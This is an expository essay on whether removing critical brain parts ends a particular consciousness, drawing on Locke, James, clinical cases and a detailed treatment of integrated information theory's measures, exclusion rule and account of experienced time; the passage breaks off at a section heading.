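# Unity and Continuity of Consciousness, and Whether Removing Critical Parts Ends a Particular Consciousness

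## What the claim says and the distinctions it needs

Consciousness is unified in that what someone sees, hears and feels at one moment forms a single experience, and continuous in that this experience runs on into the next moment. Philosophers since the seventeenth century have used these facts to explain what makes someone the same person from day to day. Some people combine them into a stronger claim, that being conscious means having one integrated experience that continues through time, and that a particular consciousness ends when it loses the parts that sustain it. A "particular consciousness" here means one individual subject's consciousness, not consciousness of the same kind in someone else or in a successor.

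The view is harder to apply to real cases than it sounds. In *Recovery of consciousness and cognition after general anesthesia in humans* (2021), Mashour, Palanca and colleagues kept 30 healthy volunteers under deep anaesthesia for three hours. A recorded voice asked them to squeeze one hand or the other, and the researchers counted consciousness as lost when a volunteer missed two sets of commands in a row. After regaining consciousness, the volunteers spent three hours doing cognitive tests.

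*Reorganization of the Social Brain* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2021) studied four adults who had each lost most of one cerebral hemisphere to epilepsy surgery, at ages from three months to 20 years. All four had finished high school. They made small talk with the investigators and laughed at jokes.

Another case is a person whose cortex, the outer layer of the brain's hemispheres, is destroyed. Ernst Kretschmer described a state "without cortex" in 1940, and *Does any aspect of mind survive brain damage* begins its history of the vegetative state with him. By the usual criteria, patients in a vegetative state show no evidence of awareness of themselves or their surroundings.

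Most readers will probably say that a particular consciousness has ended only in the patient without a cortex, but the principle behind that answer is hard to state. For three hours the anaesthetised volunteer shows no more sign of experience than the vegetative patient does. The adults with one hemisphere have lost an enormous amount of brain tissue and can still hold a conversation. So neither a lack of experience nor the amount of missing tissue settles the matter. Even the judgment about the patient without a cortex is less certain than it seems, because the diagnosis rests on an absence of evidence, and according to *When does consciousness arise?* severe but selective damage to the cortex can leave wakefulness and emotional responsiveness in place.

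### Two claims

The view combines two distinct claims. The continuity claim is that to be conscious is to have integrated experience that continues through time. The removal claim is that removing critical parts of a system ends the particular consciousness it supported. A part is critical if the system cannot support that consciousness without it.

Part of the removal claim follows from that definition, because a system that loses what it needs to support a consciousness stops supporting it. The substantive questions are which parts, if any, are critical, and whether a consciousness ends when it loses its support.

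Someone can accept the continuity claim and reject the removal claim. Experience might have to flow to be experience at all without needing any particular part to sustain it, because other parts (or an immaterial soul, for those who believe in one) could do so.

The reverse combination, which keeps integration but not flow, also has defenders, or near-defenders. In *Consciousness* (2015), the neuroscientists Tononi and Koch set out integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's causal power over itself exceeds that of its parts. They hold that each experience spans about a tenth of a second and that the apparent stream of consciousness is a succession of snapshots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) therefore groups them with those who liken experience to the still frames of a film. But parts still matter a great deal to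 them, and they predict that weakening the fibres between the hemispheres would at some point turn one mind into two.

### James and Locke

William James made the image of consciousness as a stream famous in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He defined "continuous" as "without breach, crack, or division" and considered two possible breaches in a single mind. It might go out altogether for a time, or its content might change so abruptly that what followed had no connection with what came before. He denied that content ever changes that abruptly, even when thunder interrupts a silence. A person hears the thunder as breaking the silence, so awareness of the silence continues into the hearing of the thunder.

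William James accepted that consciousness can have gaps in time, such as those caused by fainting, epilepsy and nitrous oxide. He thought that we may not notice some of these gaps because the experiences on either side join up, much as the visual field closes over the eye's blind spot. Sleepers usually do know that they have been unconscious. Even so, in James's example, when Peter and Paul wake in the same bed, Peter picks up his own thoughts from the night before and never Paul's, because he remembers his own with a "warmth and intimacy" that he cannot feel towards another man's.

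All of this concerns how a consciousness seems from the inside. James said explicitly that it might look different to an observing psychologist. His stream also continues through interruptions that would break a stream in the ordinary sense, so he is a poor authority for the idea that a consciousness must run without gaps.

John Locke linked consciousness to identity in a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*. He distinguished the "man", a living body that stays the same by carrying on one life, from the "person", a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times. For Locke, sameness of consciousness makes someone the same person, and a change of substance no more makes a new person than a change of clothes does, even "with a long or a short sleep between".

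Locke tested this by imagining amputations. If a hand is cut off and its owner no longer feels its heat or cold, the hand stops being part of the person, who remains the same person. But if someone lost a little finger and the consciousness went with it, Locke wrote, the finger would be the person, and the self would have nothing to do with the rest of the body. The removal claim needs a subject's fate to follow its consciousness, however much or little of the body is cut away, and Locke's view supports this. The claim also needs the loss of the original parts to be fatal, but Locke allowed one consciousness to continue through a succession of different substances, so losing those parts need not be fatal.

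### The argument from unity to removal

What joins the two claims is an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Unity and continuity make a particular consciousness the one it is.
2. That unity and continuity depend on certain parts of the system.
3. Without those parts, unity and continuity fail.
4. So removing those parts ends that consciousness.

**Premise 1** does not follow from the continuity claim. An account of what it is to be conscious may leave open which consciousness is which, just as knowing what makes something a river does not tell anyone which river it is. The premise therefore needs a further thesis, such as the one in Dainton's *The phenomenal self* (2008), which grounds the self in the continuity of its stream. Kant had already raised a doubt about this kind of thesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001), he thought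 that one subject might pass its thoughts to another, so that the thoughts continue although the subject does not.

The premise is about numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing rather than exactly alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* illustrates the difference with a machine that scans a person and builds a perfect duplicate in a second box. Two people wake up, each convinced of being the original, and at most one of them is right. Everyday talk blurs this difference. When relatives say that a brain injury has made someone "a different person", they normally mean that he has changed a great deal, which presupposes that he still exists. If A is numerically identical to both B and C, then B is identical to C, so one subject cannot be identical to two distinct subjects.

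"Unity" also has more than one sense. Unity at a time means that a subject experiences together what they see, hear and feel at one moment. The encyclopedia's example is Mary, who waits at a red light, watches protesters cross, feels the warm steering wheel and hears a song on the radio. There is something it is like for her to have these experiences together, beyond what each is like alone. Philosophers call experiences joined in this way co-conscious. Co-consciousness differs from what the entry calls access unity, which requires only that the same systems for reasoning and report can use the contents of the experiences. Experimenters can observe what a person reports or does with information, but they have to infer that the experiences occur together.

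Consciousness can be unified over moments or over years. In the short term, a listener hears the notes of a tune as following one another. If the listener merely recalled the earlier notes while the last one sounded, the result ought to be a chord, as the philosopher Sean Kelly pointed out. Many writers explain why we hear a succession instead by appealing to a specious present, a short interval, often put at a second or less, that seems to be present all at once. A stream of consciousness in the strict sense is a run of experience in which each stretch is experienced as leading into the next. Over days and years the link is usually memory, as with Peter and Paul, and memory can reach across hours in which there was no stream. Rashbrook-Cooper (2016), in *The stream of consciousness*, criticises attempts to define the streamlike character of experience as an absence of gaps. A defender of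 premise 1 has to choose between the short-term and long-term links, because anaesthesia breaks the first and may leave the second intact.

**Premise 2** covers two kinds of dependence. A constituting part belongs to the physical basis of the experience, while an enabling part only keeps that basis working. Tononi and Koch describe the neural correlate of an experience as the minimal set of neural mechanisms that together suffice for it, given constant background conditions such as a beating heart, oxygenated blood and activity in certain brainstem nuclei. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* likewise treats arousal, in which the brainstem has a critical role, as a prerequisite for consciousness.

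Enabling parts can be critical, since nobody stays conscious for long without a blood supply. But a heart-lung machine can do the heart's work, and no one supposes that the patient wakes up as a new subject. It is much harder to say whether anything could replace a constituting part in the same way. It is also hard to tell which parts are enabling and which are constituting. Brain activity that reliably accompanies an experience may lead up to it or result from it rather than constitute it. *Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision* discusses this difficulty as the "constitution/correlation problem".

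**Premise 3** depends on what "without" means. A surgeon can remove a part, or disconnect it and leave it in the skull, and three of the four patients Kliemann and colleagues studied had a mixture of both. A drug can also switch a part off. General anaesthesia leaves every part of the brain in place, and *Return of the Righting Reflex Does Not Portend Recovery of Cognitive Function* notes that its goal is a reversible state.

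Tononi and Koch also distinguish neurons that are inactive from neurons that have been inactivated. On their theory, a silent neuron still contributes to experience because it could have fired, and its silence affects what the system may do next. A disabled neuron contributes nothing, even though it is just as silent. Disabling a part therefore has the same effect on the experience of that moment as removing it. But the two may differ a great deal in whether the same subject can come back, since a disabled part is still there and could recover.

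The premise also assumes that no other part takes over the function of the one removed, but an ability does not always require the parts it usually depends on. Kliemann and colleagues studied people with only one working hemisphere and found surprisingly typical networks in it for thinking about other people's minds and bodies, though these networks normally span both hemispheres.

### Five things that removal can do

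The conclusion speaks of ending a consciousness. Removing a part might do any of the following, and only some of them deserve that word:

- It can change the content of experience. Locke's amputee no longer feels heat and cold in the hand, and is otherwise as before.
- It can reduce experience. Pfeiffer, Pfeifer and Isenmann (2014), in *Cerebral hypoxia, missing cortical somatosensory evoked potentials and recovery of consciousness*, describe a woman who survived a cardiac arrest with signs of damage on both sides of her visual and sensorimotor cortex. She was shut off from sensory and visual experience and could not move at will, yet she kept her command of several languages.
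- It can suspend experience, which stops and later resumes. Some people with severe brain injuries pass from coma through a vegetative state and back to consciousness.
- It can divide one consciousness into two, as Tononi and Koch predict for the fibres between the hemispheres. Locke saw the possibility as well: the severed finger might carry off the old consciousness while the body at once acquired one of its own.
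- It can end the subject, so that no later experience, anywhere, will be that subject's experience.

Some losses may do none of these. The cerebellum holds 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and Tononi and Koch report that people who lose nearly all of it move and speak badly but do not complain of any loss of consciousness.

Changing or reducing a subject's experience leaves the subject with different or poorer experience, although reducing it further and further must eventually leave no experience at all. Tononi and Koch ask whether an island of working cortex in an otherwise ruined brain would still experience anything, and how big it would have to be to do so.

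"Ends" could refer to any of the remaining three. When experience is suspended, a stretch of the stream has ended. The subject has also ended only if it cannot continue to exist when its experiences stop. Many people would say it can, as long as the brain keeps its capacity for consciousness, which is the ability to produce experience even when it isn't doing so.

Division is stranger because experience need not stop at any point. Philosophers usually discuss it by imagining a surgeon who transplants each half of one person's brain into a different head. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal identity, many conclude that the original person is neither of the two who wake up, since one person cannot be identical with two, and that "fission is death". Others reply that two people shared the body all along and the surgeon merely separated them. On the first view,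 a consciousness might end even though every part that constituted it still works.

The anaesthetised volunteer described at the start lost consciousness only in the sense that a stretch of experience ended. Losing a hemisphere seems to have changed or reduced the four adults' experience rather than ended it, since each plainly still has some. The patient without a cortex is the most likely example of a subject who has ended, though doctors cannot observe that directly. Doctors began to call some vegetative states "permanent" because recovery after more than 12 months is so improbable, so the word is a forecast about whether experience will return. The end of a consciousness also need not be the end of a human being. The patient's body carries on one life, which is all that Locke required for the same "man", and philosophers who think that people simply are living organisms would say that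 the patient still exists, alive but without a mind.

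## How parts form one consciousness in integrated information theory

The argument for the removal claim needs a way to distinguish the parts of a brain that constitute a consciousness from those that only keep it working, and integrated information theory supplies one. Giulio Tononi proposed the theory in 2004, and *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) sets out its current version. Roughly, a set of units such as neurons supports one consciousness if the set as a whole affects itself beyond what its parts do separately, and does so more than any other set that shares units with it. On this view, a part is critical if the units that remain after its removal no longer form such a set.

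### From experience to physical requirements

Albantakis and colleagues start from experience and ask which properties every experience must have. They identify five, in addition to the fact that experience exists, and call them axioms. They then turn each axiom into a requirement on whatever physically supports the experience.

| Axiom about experience | Requirement on its physical basis |
|---|---|
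| Intrinsicality: it exists for itself | The units affect one another, whatever they do to things outside |
| Information: it is this specific experience | The units' current state picks out one particular cause and one particular effect |
| Integration: it is one whole | The units do this together, and no division into separate parts captures it |
| Exclusion: it has this content, no less and no more | A definite set of units does this |
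| Composition: it has structure, such as a body lying on a bed | Groups of units within the set have their own causes and effects, and these overlap |

Proponents of integrated information theory defend each axiom by arguing that nobody can conceive of an experience that violates it. Someone who tries to imagine an experience without unity, for instance, ends up imagining two experiences, each of them unified. Flow and change in time are not axioms, because people can conceive of experiences without them and, according to these proponents, some have had such experiences through meditation or drugs. They therefore accept the part of the continuity claim about integration but not the part about flow.

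The requirements do not follow logically from the axioms. Albantakis and colleagues call the step an "inference to a good explanation", and it relies on their assumption that to exist physically is to be able to both undergo and produce effects. The argument about unity shows that any experience is a single experience, but one brain might still have several at once. The theory needs exclusion to rule this out, and exclusion is the least secure of the five. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) defend the theory against several misreadings, but they describe exclusion as arguably the only axiom that is not obvious from introspection. They still think it is a reasonable assumption.

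### Measuring integration

The calculation begins with a table that gives, for every state a system could be in, the probability of each possible next state. Researchers have to fill in the table by setting the units to each state in turn and observing what follows, because they could mistake correlations for causes if they only watched. To assess one set of units within a larger system, theorists hold everything outside the set fixed in its current state.

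Integrated information theory then identifies the effect that the set, in its current state, has on itself. It scores each possible next state by taking how much the current state raises that state's probability above chance, on a logarithmic scale, and multiplying this by the probability itself. The state with the highest score is the set's effect. A matching calculation that runs backwards finds the set's cause.

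To test for integration, theorists cut the set into parts and replace some of the signals between the parts with random noise. Let p be the probability that the intact set gives to its effect, and q the probability that remains after the cut. The loss is then:

p × log₂(p ÷ q)

They do the same for the cause and keep the smaller of the two losses, since the theory demands power in both directions.

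Integrated information theory treats a system as only as unified as its weakest join. Of the many ways to cut the system, it therefore uses the one that makes the least difference relative to the number of possible connections severed. The loss across that cut is φs, the system's integrated information. Without the adjustment for the number of connections, the calculation might separate single units and miss a weak bridge between two large clusters.

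Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, show how a weak join lowers φs in networks of four noisy units. In a network with evenly spread connections, φs was 0.34, or 48% of the power the network had over itself before any cut. In another, whose units formed two strongly connected pairs with weak links between them, φs was 0.15, or 21%, and the weakest join lay between the pairs.

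### Two units that copy each other

Two units, A and B, are enough to show how the measure works and how it has changed. Each can be on or off. A wire runs in each direction between them, and at every step each unit copies the state the other had one step earlier. Both are off now, so both stay off.

Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, used a quantity called effective information. It is calculated for two parts of a system by driving one with random signals, measuring how much of that randomness appears in the other, repeating this in the opposite direction and adding the results. If random signals from part A produce 1 bit of variation in part B, and random signals from B produce 1 bit in A, the total is 2 bits. Cutting the connection from B to A leaves 1 bit, because A still drives B, so the pair scores lower but still counts as integrated. In one of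 Tononi's own examples, a chain of four elements, each feeding only the next, scored 10 bits.

The conclusion about the intact pair is the same in version 4.0. The pair is certain to stay off, so p is 1. If both wires carried noise, each unit would be as likely to be on as off, and the chance of both being off would be a quarter. The loss is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ¼), which is 2. Cutting only one wire gives a loss of 1, so the loss per wire is the same for all three possible cuts. When cuts tie, the theorists use the largest loss, so φs is 2 "intrinsic bits", or bits weighted by probability. The cause side gives the same figure, because only one earlier state could have led to this one.

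Suppose the wire from B to A is severed, and A goes on or off at random. One of the cuts that the theory considers removes only B's influence on A. That influence is already gone, so this cut changes nothing and φs is zero. As Marshall and colleagues explain, a unit that receives signals from a system but sends none back plays no role in determining what the rest of the system does, so the system cannot include it as a part. Neither A nor B acts on itself, so neither has a φs above zero on its own.

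One wire was therefore critical, even though the other still carries its full bit. Strictly speaking, the intact pair has a minuscule experience under the theory, but Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, call such tiny systems "ontological dust" and say they are not conscious in any meaningful way.

How much a system can lose and remain integrated depends on its wiring. Albantakis and colleagues analyse six units in a ring, each copying the one before, and find a φs of 1.74. Breaking any link turns the ring into a one-way chain with a φs of zero, so every link is critical. A network with many cross-connections can lose a unit and still form a smaller integrated set.

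### Only the maximum counts

In a brain, a great many overlapping sets of units have some integrated information, presumably including the whole cortex, the cortex minus one neuron, and the left half of the cortex. If each set were conscious, one brain would contain an enormous number of separate consciousnesses. The exclusion rule prevents this. Among sets that share units, only the one with the highest φs is conscious, and it is called a complex. To find all the complexes in a system, theorists pick out the set with the highest φs, put its units aside, and repeat the search on the rest.

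Marshall and colleagues ran this search on eight units and found three complexes: a single unit with a strong connection to itself (φs of 0.49), a cluster of five (0.12) and a pair (0.06). The cluster is a complex despite its lower value because only overlapping sets exclude one another, and it shares no units with the single unit.

A system of two halves joined by a bridge shows how the rule applies to division. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration, and every set it omits has a lower φs.

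| Strength of the bridge | φs of the whole | φs of the left half | φs of the right half | Conscious sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.90 | The whole |
| 60% | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.90 | The whole |
| 51% | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 | The whole |
| 50% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | Left half, right half |
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | Left half, right half |

Between 51% and 50% the φs of the whole drops by only 0.02, but one subject gives way to two. At 50% the whole still has a higher φs than the right half. That doesn't save it, because it overlaps the left half, whose φs is higher again. With the left half's units put aside, the right half has the highest φs of what remains, so it becomes a complex too. (If the whole and the left half tied exactly, neither would count, according to Marshall and colleagues.)

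In 2004, Tononi simulated cutting the corpus callosum, the main connection between the brain's hemispheres. His network had two groups of elements with similar internal wiring, joined by "callosal" connections, and together they formed one main complex. When he cut the connections, two smaller complexes replaced it, one for each hemisphere. He also found a third, much less integrated complex that included both hemispheres and a "subcortical" element that gave them common input. He concluded that the hemispheres remained, in a sense, a single entity, although they shared very little information.

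The theory no longer allows that conclusion. In the 2004 version, an element could belong to several complexes at once. In version 3.0, presented in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) ruled that only one of any group of overlapping sets can be conscious, which excludes the faint joint complex. The same cut to the same network therefore leaves two subjects, without the trace of a third that the earlier version allowed. The model shows what the definitions imply for wiring that Tononi chose, so it is not evidence about what happens in a patient.

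It does lead to Tononi and Koch's prediction about patients. Tononi and Boly state the prediction more sharply, writing that as transmission across the callosum weakened, one consciousness "would suddenly split into two" after a minor change in transmission. The suddenness comes entirely from the exclusion rule, since φs changes smoothly in the table. Someone who thinks that unity comes in degrees would instead expect a gradual separation. This would be hard to test even if researchers could weaken a callosum so finely, because the hemispheres would exchange almost the same signals just before and just after the split, and the patient would presumably behave almost the same way.

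### Finding the subject and describing its experience

The theory uses φs to identify which units make up a subject. A second quantity, Φ or "big phi", measures how much structure that subject's experience has.

To calculate Φ, theorists examine every group of units inside the complex, from single units upwards. If a group has a cause and an effect within the complex that do not reduce to those of its parts, it contributes a "distinction". Where the causes or effects of several distinctions overlap on the same units in the same state, they form a "relation". Φ is the sum of the integrated information of all the distinctions and relations. Albantakis and colleagues hold that an experience is identical to the structure these distinctions and relations form. Seeing a book on a table, for instance, would consist of distinctions for the book and the table, bound by relations.

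Systems with the same φs can have very different values of Φ. Albantakis and colleagues compare three small circuits that all count eight inputs and then produce an output. Two of them have a φs of 2, so each is a single complex, but Φ is 21.01 in one and 3.64 in the other. In the third circuit, one unit feeds the other two but receives no input from them, so φs is zero and the circuit splits into two smaller complexes. The ring of six units has a Φ of 7.65, while six units with more varied cross-connections have a Φ of 6,747.

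In 2004, Tononi used a single measure, Φ, both to identify which elements form a complex and to measure how much consciousness it has. One of his models from that time shows why it helps to separate these uses. He linked three groups of elements, representing visual, auditory and higher areas, into one complex with a Φ of 61 bits. When he functionally disconnected the auditory group, the complex shrank to the other two groups, but its Φ was still 57 bits. A subject like that would lose all auditory experience, while its Φ would hardly change.

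Removing a part can therefore have several results under the theory. If the remaining units still form the complex with the highest φs in their neighbourhood, a subject remains, usually with a smaller or different structure of experience. If the loss leaves two groups of units only weakly connected, there may be two subjects. If only scattered fragments are left, nobody would ordinarily call any of them conscious.

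The theory also distinguishes the parts that constitute an experience from those that only enable it. The units inside the complex constitute the experience, and Tononi and Boly treat everything else the complex depends on as a background condition. A part can be active and well connected but still fall outside the complex. The brain as a whole is highly integrated, but Albantakis and colleagues suspect that a subset of regions, mostly towards the back of the cortex, has a much higher φs. If so, those regions alone would constitute the subject.

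### Silent parts and disabled parts

Tononi and Koch's distinction between inactive and inactivated neurons follows from how the theory defines causal power, as the two copying units show. Both are off and will stay off. If someone jams B so that it can never switch on, the units' activity doesn't change, now or later, but φs falls from 2 to zero.

This is because the table of probabilities covers what the units would do in every state. Once B has only one possible state, it can no longer make a difference to A and becomes a fixed part of A's surroundings.

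Albantakis and colleagues show the same thing in a network of five units. When all five are working and one particular unit is on, the network forms a complex with 21 distinctions and a Φ of 10.79. Turning that unit off barely alters the number of distinctions and slightly raises Φ, so the experience would be different but no poorer. Fixing the unit permanently off produces the same pattern of activity as turning it off, but shrinks the complex to four units, with 14 distinctions and a Φ of 3.31.

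Tononi applied this to seeing a plain blue screen. The neurons that would contribute to seeing red are silent, but blue looks the way it does partly because it isn't red. If a surgeon removed these silent neurons, he argued, the person would no longer see the same blue but a less differentiated colour, perhaps like those seen by people with one form of colour blindness. He also considered the reverse case, in which electrodes make every neuron fire exactly as in a conscious brain, but the synapses are all blocked. He argued that this brain would have no experience, despite having the same activity.

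These claims distinguish the theory from any view on which experience depends only on what neurons are doing at the time. The evidence for them is thin. Tononi and Boly cite an experiment in which researchers repeatedly flashed two nearby spots together to temporarily strengthen the connections between the corresponding patches of visual cortex. Afterwards, participants saw two other, more distant spots as closer together. That fits the idea that changing connections changes experience, but Tononi and Boly say only that the activity the distant spots triggered was "presumably unchanged", and a difference in activity would explain the result more simply.

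In an exploratory study, trained meditators' brainwaves weakened across a broad range of frequencies when the meditators reached a state of vivid but empty awareness. Weaker brainwaves may mean that fewer neurons were firing, but they don't show that a nearly silent cortex can be conscious.

Attributing experience to silent systems also raises a problem, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014. A grid of inactive logic gates can have an arbitrarily high Φ if it is big enough. Barrett and colleagues reply that Φ does not measure "more consciousness" in every sense. According to the theory's account of space, such a grid would experience an empty expanse and have no sense of time, however large it was. They accept that people may still find it implausible that the grid experiences anything.

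### Objections to the exclusion rule

Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, argues that exclusion makes consciousness depend on a comparison, like being the tallest person in a room. Suppose that a brain region, S, lies inside a larger region that is conscious. The larger region has higher integrated information, so S by itself is not conscious. Suppose also that an exact physical duplicate of S is connected to simple devices, instead of the rest of a brain, and that these feed it the same signals at the same times. Nothing that overlaps the duplicate has higher integrated information, so the duplicate is conscious. S and its duplicate therefore differ in whether they are conscious, even though they are physically the same inside and go through the same changes.

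If this is right, adding parts could end a particular consciousness, even if none of the original parts were lost. Blackmon imagines neuroscientists who embed the physical basis of someone's consciousness in a larger, more integrated system and arrange for the original neurons to behave exactly as they would have otherwise. By the exclusion rule, that set of neurons would no longer be conscious.

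Defenders have several replies. Tononi has argued that positing one subject is simpler than positing many overlapping subjects whose existence would make no further difference. Blackmon answers that the rule reduces the number of subjects only by allowing physically identical things to differ in whether they are conscious.

The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch also sees a conflict between exclusion and the intrinsic nature of consciousness. She would resolve it by denying that more fundamental properties constitute consciousness. Blackmon points out that S and its duplicate would still differ.

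Barrett and colleagues reply that an experience is "intrinsic" if it does not depend on any outside observer's point of view, even if outside matter affects whether it occurs. This definition removes the contradiction between the theory's axioms, but the odd result about S remains, and anyone who thinks that exact physical duplicates must be alike in consciousness will still reject the rule.

Blackmon's own solution is to let conscious systems overlap. He supports it with the Wada test, in which doctors anaesthetise one hemisphere and then the other before surgery. One patient described looking at objects while the left hemisphere was anaesthetised and having "no words" for any of them. Blackmon argues that noticing the loss of an ability normally requires having had it before. Since the right hemisphere notices the loss, it was probably already conscious, as part of a larger conscious brain.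 A defender of exclusion can reply that the complex contracts into the working hemisphere and expands again when the drug wears off. Blackmon objects that the right hemisphere would then either have false memories of being conscious or remember the whole brain's experience rather than its own.

This objection assumes that a subject is a particular region of the brain. If one subject can persist while the units that support it change, the patient remembers their own earlier experience, and the Wada test gives no special support to overlap.

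### Objections to the measure

Another problem is that nobody can calculate these quantities for a brain. The calculation is too large, and according to Barrett and colleagues, φs and Φ are also not well defined for real physical systems. The formulas need the probability of each next state given only the present state. They also require a search through every way of dividing a system into units and time steps to find the division with the highest φs. Under many of these divisions, the next state also depends on earlier states. For example, a description that records only whether a neuron is firing leaves out whether it is still recovering from its last spike, which affects what it does next. In such cases the formulas give no unique answer. One proposed repair averages over all possible histories, but the result does not always settle on a stable value.

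Theorists have so far applied the full calculation only to toy networks of a few on-off units. Albantakis and colleagues present their examples as illustrations and describe the theory as a work in progress. Tononi and Boly also assume that the physical world has a finest grain and updates in discrete steps, which would help. They also report comparisons of coarser and finer units in small systems. None of this work yields a number for a brain, and without one nobody can say how weak a real corpus callosum would have to be for one consciousness to become two.

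In people, researchers have measured something simpler than Φ, called the perturbational complexity index. They send a magnetic pulse through the skull and calculate how varied the brain's electrical response is. The index is high when people are awake or dreaming and low in dreamless sleep and under anaesthetics that abolish experience. Barrett and colleagues insist that it is a proxy for Φ, much as national income is a proxy for a country's standard of living, and not an approximation, which would have a known limit on its error. Tononi and Boly themselves call it a "crude proxy". The results support the general idea that consciousness goes with brain activity that is both varied and integrated. Barrett and colleagues note that weaker versions of the theory fit the results equally well, and arguably so do rival theories.

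Some critics have gone further and called the theory untestable. Tononi and Boly reply that theorists can test it on adults who can report their experiences, and only then extend it to patients, animals and machines that cannot. For example, they can test its predictions about the importance of the back of the cortex and the effects of changing connections without changing activity. Results could count against those predictions, so to that extent the charge is too strong.

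It has more force against the exclusion rule. Blackmon points out that if many overlapping subjects shared a brain, each of them could look inward, find no one else and report that it was alone. People would therefore report being a single subject whether or not the rule is true, and the predicted sudden split depends on the rule.

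## Whether a subject lasts from moment to moment in integrated information theory

Every calculation in integrated information theory starts from a system in its current state. The result identifies a subject at that moment and the parts it depends on, which provides much of the support needed for the claim that removing critical parts ends a particular consciousness. It does not settle whether the subject a moment later is the same one. The theory's proponents also deny that an experience goes on through time. Tononi and Boly write that what exists is "not a process, but a structure, albeit one that is constantly renewed".

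Each structure belongs to a single state of the system, which they suggest might correspond to 30 milliseconds in a human brain. Tononi and Koch had put the duration at about a tenth of a second. In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) likewise use "an experience" only for the shortest moment of experience. A system that formed a large complex for one such state and then fell apart would therefore have been fully conscious during that state. If that is right, the continuity claim is false, because a system can be conscious without having any later experience.

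### How a single state can feel extended in time

People hear melodies, and even a short melody lasts far longer than 30 milliseconds. In *Why does time feel the way it does?*, Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024) try to explain how a single brief state can contain the feeling of one note following another.

Their model is a row of seven units, labelled a to g, each on or off. Each unit connects more strongly to its neighbour on one side than on the other, an arrangement they call a directed grid. A second row of units, outside the complex, feeds sounds into the grid with a delay. A sound first switches on g, and its trace then moves one place towards a every 30 milliseconds. In the state they analyse, d and g are on, so one note has just sounded and another sounded about 90 milliseconds earlier. The whole grid holds a trace of the last 210 milliseconds.

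An observer could tell the order of past sounds from the row only by already knowing which end was the recent one, so a trace of those sounds is not enough for a feeling of time. Comolatti and colleagues therefore look at the causes and effects that groups of units have within the row. Because the connections are lopsided, the group cdef has its cause in def, towards the recent end, and its effect in cde, towards the older end. They identify groups like this with felt "moments", each of which points away from now and towards what has just passed. Of the 127 possible groups, 79 have a cause and an effect that do not reduce to those of their parts. Comolatti and colleagues concentrate on the nearly one third of these that consist of neighbouring units.

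Three relations tie the moments together:

- **Inclusion:** The moment bcdef contains both cdef and bcde. A moment that contained no others would feel like a bare instant.
- **Connection:** The moments cdef and bcde overlap on cde, which is itself a moment. The overlap is lopsided, so one of them comes before the other.
- **Fusion:** Together, cdef and bcde make up bcdef, with nothing left over. Without this, time would feel broken into fragments.

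Integrated information theory treats space similarly. In a grid with even connections, a group of units has its cause and its effect in the same units, so nothing points away from anything else. The theorists think this is why space feels extended but does not seem to flow.

The length of the felt present depends on how many units the row contains. Tononi and Boly use the example of a one-second present, which would need about 33 units at 30 milliseconds each.

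So far this is a conjecture about brains. Comolatti and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about whether and where the brain contains directed grids, and they suggest looking in the areas that handle sound, speech and music. They predict that artificially activating units near the older end of a grid would make a stimulus seem to have happened earlier, and activating units near the recent end would make it seem to be happening now. Grasso and colleagues still list these as predictions.

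It also isn't obvious why the order that lopsided causes and effects give the moments should feel like something passing. To explain this, the theorists rely on their general claim that an experience is identical to a structure of this kind.

If they are right, the feeling of flow is not evidence that anyone has lasted from one moment to the next, because the structure depends only on the connections and the current state. Suppose someone built a suitable brain from scratch and set its units directly to the state in which d and g are on. The resulting subject would seem to hear two notes in succession, even though no notes had sounded and no earlier subject had existed.

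The account also contains nothing that joins one structure to the next. Inclusion, connection and fusion hold only among moments within a single structure. According to Comolatti and colleagues, every tick of the clock in principle brings a new structure, and over many ticks these structures are identical or nearly so. "Identical" here means exactly alike, not numerically identical. On this theory, the flow that makes experience seem like a stream exists within each experience and is separate from the succession of experiences.

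### Dreamless sleep and the subject who wakes

Tononi and Boly write that in dreamless sleep, "as far as I am concerned, I cease to exist". A friend watching would see the same body, with the same weight and all its organs intact. But a small chemical change has altered how cortical neurons affect one another, and the large complex has broken up into many tiny ones.

Taken with the rest of their view, the words "as far as I am concerned" suggest that the sleeper stops existing, rather than merely stops noticing anything. They hold that only conscious entities exist in their own right, and that a sleeping body exists only for something else, such as the friend. Sleep can break up a complex, as removing parts can, so a subject can stop existing without losing any part of its brain.

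It is less clear what would make the person who wakes up the same subject as before. Tononi and Boly write as if the subject were the same, but they do not state a criterion. The theory offers several possible criteria.

The most natural candidate for what makes the subject the same after sleep is the brain itself, since much the same neurons, with much the same connections, support the complex before and after. But Tononi and Boly also hold that while a subject exists, its neurons do not exist in their own right; only the structure they specify does. If the same neurons make the waking subject the same, its identity depends on something that, on their view, exists only from the outside. This is awkward, though not contradictory, for a theory that starts from what exists for itself.

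Similarity between the two structures will not do, because a duplicate's structure would be just as similar.

A causal link looks more promising. Proponents of the theory have a separate method for identifying which earlier states caused which later ones, and Tononi and Boly describe causal processes that "stream together". They use this method in their account of free will, arguing that a decision someone made many years ago may have changed the connections in their brain and so made them responsible for the person they became. This assumes that the person who made the decision is the same person who now bears the responsibility.

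On this basis, one could say that a later experience belongs to the same subject if earlier experiences helped to cause it in the right way. This criterion would work across a night's sleep, because changes in connections last that long. But Tononi and Boly do not propose it. They compare causal processes to bodies and other things that are cohesive without being subjects.

### When the complex moves

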